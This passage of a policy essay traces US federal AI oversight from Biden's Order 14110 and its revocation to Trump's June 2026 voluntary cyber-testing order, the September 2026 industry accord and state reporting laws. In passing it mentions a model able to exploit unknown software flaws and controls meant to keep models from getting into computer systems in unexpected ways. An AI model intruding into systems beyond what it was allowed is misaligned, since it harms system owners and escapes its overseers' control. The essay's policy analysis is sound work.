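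The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights, but introduced licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Harithas had expected the Diffusion rule to hurt the first four. He had noted that Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were leasing large amounts of capacity in Malaysia. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports similar suspicions about Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore.

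Biden's cloud provision would have applied to foreign customers of any nationality, but only when they trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The current rule applies only to companies from the listed places, but it covers any use of the chips above the threshold and requires permission rather than a report. Biden's provision would have covered a British or Indian company training a dangerous model on rented American chips, but the current rule does not.

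How much the new rule restricts China will depend on how many licences BIS grants. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, but considers a middle path more likely. Two months before the rule, Wessner (2026) of CSIS argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

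## CSIS on the order's dependence on Congress and its revocation

BIS finished neither the reporting rule nor the cloud regulations before Biden left office. Congress had not written either duty into law, so Trump could cancel Biden's instructions on his own. CSIS analysts had pointed to the order's dependence on Congress from the beginning, but they were considering what the order could achieve, not how long it would last.

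### Early warnings about Congress

In the first CSIS commentary, Lewis, Benson and Frank called Congress "the biggest obstacle to progress in making AI safer". They said the powers Congress had already granted were limited in some areas, and gave privacy as their main example. Congress had passed no general privacy law, which left a patchwork of state laws, with California's the largest. Existing powers were similarly limited on visas. They welcomed the order's plan to modernise the visa process for AI researchers, but expected little from it unless the cap on highly skilled applicants rose.

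They also thought much of the order was unfinished. It addressed the risks of discrimination and job losses mostly through studies and statements of principle. Agencies, which they described as understaffed, would have to develop most of the measures further, which made the order "a kind of workplan as much as a rule". The reporting duty was part rule and part workplan, since it included a mandatory survey but no final regulation.

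Lewis, Benson and Frank concluded that regulating AI would require "durable buy-in" from companies and other countries. Industry was already divided over the order. Microsoft welcomed it, while NetChoice complained of red tape and warned that it would damage America's standing as a technology leader. Industry support could have made the order easier to enforce but could not have protected it from revocation.

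In January 2024, Allen and Adamson wrote that the order's efficacy "depends upon Congress passing legislation and budget allowances". They asked whether AI regulation would remain largely bipartisan and how quickly a bill could pass in an election year.

Neither text mentions revocation. Allen and Adamson treated the 2024 elections as a scheduling problem for Congress, while Lewis, Benson and Frank were concerned with whether outside support would last. They also presented Biden's order as reviving an AI rulemaking process that had lagged since an order Trump signed in February 2019, which suggests that they expected some continuity between the parties.

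CSIS analysts foresaw that the order would be weak. Its weakness and its revocation both resulted from the lack of a law requiring AI developers to report. Such a law would have given BIS clearer authority, and Trump could not have repealed it alone.

### The revocation and the replacement order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it 59th of 78 revoked items. In the introduction, Trump criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason related to AI. He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including the one on AI, and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

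Three days later, the White House issued the replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Where agencies could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda to agencies, and the president's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

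The new order contains no reporting requirement for developers. Trump had also frozen new regulations across the government, according to a guide to his first week by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. BIS's reporting rule was still a proposal. Within a few days, the instruction behind it had been revoked and the freeze had blocked it, at least temporarily, from becoming final.

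### The case for revocation

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The R Street Institute, whose analyst Adam Thierer had criticised the order before Congress, made a more careful case in its response to the replacement order.

The paper's main argument was about Biden's authority to regulate AI. He had used the Defense Production Act to justify a broad programme of regulation, although Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The paper argued that even a body that some in Congress and industry wanted to keep, such as the AI Safety Institute, should exist only if Congress authorised it and limited its powers.

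R Street also considered the order unnecessary. Trump's budget office had already told agencies, in guidance issued in January 2020, to avoid "a precautionary approach" and to consider alternatives to regulation, such as voluntary standards and pilot programmes. R Street called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based".

A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies turn rules to their own advantage. AEI's *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) describes the order as a top-down, one-size-fits-all measure that threatened innovation.

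The argument about authority is the hardest to answer because it would hold even if the order had cost companies nothing. R Street saw Biden's reliance on executive action as an attempt to do Congress's job. Lewis, Benson and Frank accepted the same limit on presidential power, but they thought Biden relied on executive action because Congress had failed to legislate.

The claim about innovation is less convincing when applied to the reporting requirement, which BIS expected to affect no more than 15 companies. "One-size-fits-all" is also an odd description of an order that gave separate tasks to the agencies responsible for banking, power and biological research.

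### Pearl and Allen on the change of policy

Matt Pearl's commentary for CSIS covered Trump's first week in technology policy, with about two paragraphs on the AI orders. He judged that the revocation and the replacement together marked a shift away from having the federal government examine the details of companies' models. He did not say whether the shift was wise or discuss the reporting duty separately.

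Pearl saw one possible exception in the replacement order's call for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump had put similar language in the charter of his science advisory council, and if he meant it seriously, the government might still involve itself in models' output. Pearl worried that companies developing products quickly would fear penalties for accidentally breaking such a policy, and urged the administration to keep talking to them.

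Pearl thought the orders Trump had left in place deserved equal attention, above all Biden's orders on cybersecurity. Chinese hackers had recently broken into American telecoms networks, in the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, and into the Treasury. Pearl took Trump's restraint as evidence that the administration did not want to give adversaries new openings. He did not expect every Biden cyber policy to survive, but thought those protecting critical infrastructure had the best chance because both parties supported them.

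Events have supported much of this. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on removing ideological bias from AI models, so the exception was real. Cybersecurity also led the administration to return to examining models in 2026, although Pearl was writing about defending networks and did not predict that. His main judgement needs qualifying, because Trump ended compulsory reporting but the Commerce Department kept testing models with companies' consent.

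Allen's view of the revocation is harder to establish. *Predicting AI Policy in the Second Trump Administration*, a CSIS podcast episode from November 2024, covered Trump's first-term record and his likely approach to safety, export controls and open models. The published description lists these topics without Allen's conclusions and does not mention Biden's order. The description of *Week 1 of the Trump administration, AGI timelines, and DeepSeek*, the episode of 27 January 2025, shows that discussion of the repeal began one minute in and that Trump's own order received between five and six minutes, but it includes no opinion on either. CSIS does not appear to have published a transcript of either episode.

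Six days before the revocation, Allen discussed the limits of executive orders in CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025). It covered a different Biden order, signed that day, which offered federal land for data centres powered by clean energy. Biden officials had told him the order was roughly the most they could do without Congress. Allen said that having an order on the books was different from having a White House "cracking the whip" on agencies to carry it out. He expected Trump to keep the idea of using federal land but change the terms.

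That was a good forecast. Trump did not revoke the data-centre order on his first day, which Frazier thought might reflect his wish to see the AI sector grow, and in July he signed his own order promoting data centres on federal land. But Allen's reasoning is hard to apply to Order 14110. Biden's data-centre plan was useful to Trump because he wanted more data centres, but he had no comparable use for the safety reports.

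### The Action Plan and the state laws

The action plan that Trump had requested in January came out in July 2025. None of the CSIS analysts who responded to it compared it with Biden's order, but some returned to the same questions. Navin Girishankar, who heads CSIS's economic security department, praised the plan's ambition and described it as a bet that deregulation would deliver "innovation with safety".

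Lewis praised the plan for not obsessing over "potential (and often imaginary) AI risks". He compared such fears to the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to catastrophe, which has stood at minutes to midnight for most of its 78 years. This was consistent with his 2023 approval of an order that avoided the phrase "existential risk". But he had also thought in 2023 that sharing test results with the government would make developers more careful, and in 2025 he did not say whether the loss of this sharing mattered.

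Carol Kuntz, an adjunct fellow, was less satisfied, writing that AI was still advancing faster than policy. She took Trump's orders as a signal that everyone else should start shaping the technology in the public interest. She argued that organisations that use AI should hire experts to find and measure its errors, and that foundations could pay for tools that help individuals do the same.

By then the states were passing their own AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states whose rules the administration considered onerous. Aalok Mehta criticised the order the next day in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*.

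Mehta objected to suppressing state AI laws before a federal framework existed to replace them, but he did not object to the replacement itself. States had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and enacted over 100. He expected the differences between state laws to become a real burden, but saw little evidence that they had slowed AI development so far. Congress had itself refused to suppress the state laws, removing a moratorium on them from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

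Mehta's argument resembles the warning from 2023, though he did not mention Biden's order. Like Lewis, Benson and Frank, he used privacy as the example of what happens when Congress does not act. He wrote that Congress had been working on a comprehensive privacy law for more than 20 years, so the public had good reason to doubt promises of a future AI law.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some officials then considered rules much stricter than Biden's. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves new medicines.

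The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), was far milder. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold for classing a model as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

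Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called this the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before deployment. But in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Mehta and Lauryn Williams doubted that the order would change much in practice, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models for national security risks before release. They saw the order as extending that testing to more agencies.

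Mehta and Williams also described how the order became weaker. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but the White House canceled the event at the last minute after some of those executives objected and some of the president's advisers had doubts. A leaked draft gave the government 90 days of access, which was later cut to 30. Mehta and Williams attributed the cut partly to officials who feared that regulation would make America lose its lead over China.

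One of their criticisms goes further than the order's text supports. They wrote that giving the White House chief of staff a role in designating covered models suggested a preference for political over technical expertise. The order requires agencies to consult the chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director, when they design the designation process. But it leaves the designation to the director of the National Security Agency, who must consult technical and security officials.

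Mehta and Williams made no comparison with Biden's order. The two texts differ as follows:

| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump's framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Test for coverage | Computing power, provisionally | Cyber ability, in classified tests |
| What officials receive | Information, including test results | Access to the model itself |
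| Timing | Ongoing, including planned training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | Not covered |

Trump's framework is stronger in one respect, because officials with access to a model can test it themselves. Biden's order left them dependent on companies' findings, which was Allen and Adamson's main concern in 2024. Measuring a model's ability directly also avoids the weakness of a threshold based on computing power.

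In other respects the government has lost a lot. Companies can decline to take part, and the framework gives officials no right to learn about planned training runs or how companies protect their model weights. The framework covers only cyber risks, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify. Because it rests on an executive order, the next president could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

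### Oversight in December 2026

Trump and six companies agreed on a broader set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

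The companies set dates for these promises in early December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

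In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it lets companies decide how much oversight they face. Biden's order had at least required companies to tell the government what they found.

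Compulsory reporting now exists mainly in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). These duties overlap only partly with the one Trump revoked, which covered training plans and security before any incident. Trump cannot revoke the state requirements, but his administration has begun to contest state AI laws in court. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

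Congress could settle the matter, but by early December 2026 it had passed no law on frontier models. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025, would go further than Biden did by requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned in August that the dispute over pre-emption could derail such bills. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.
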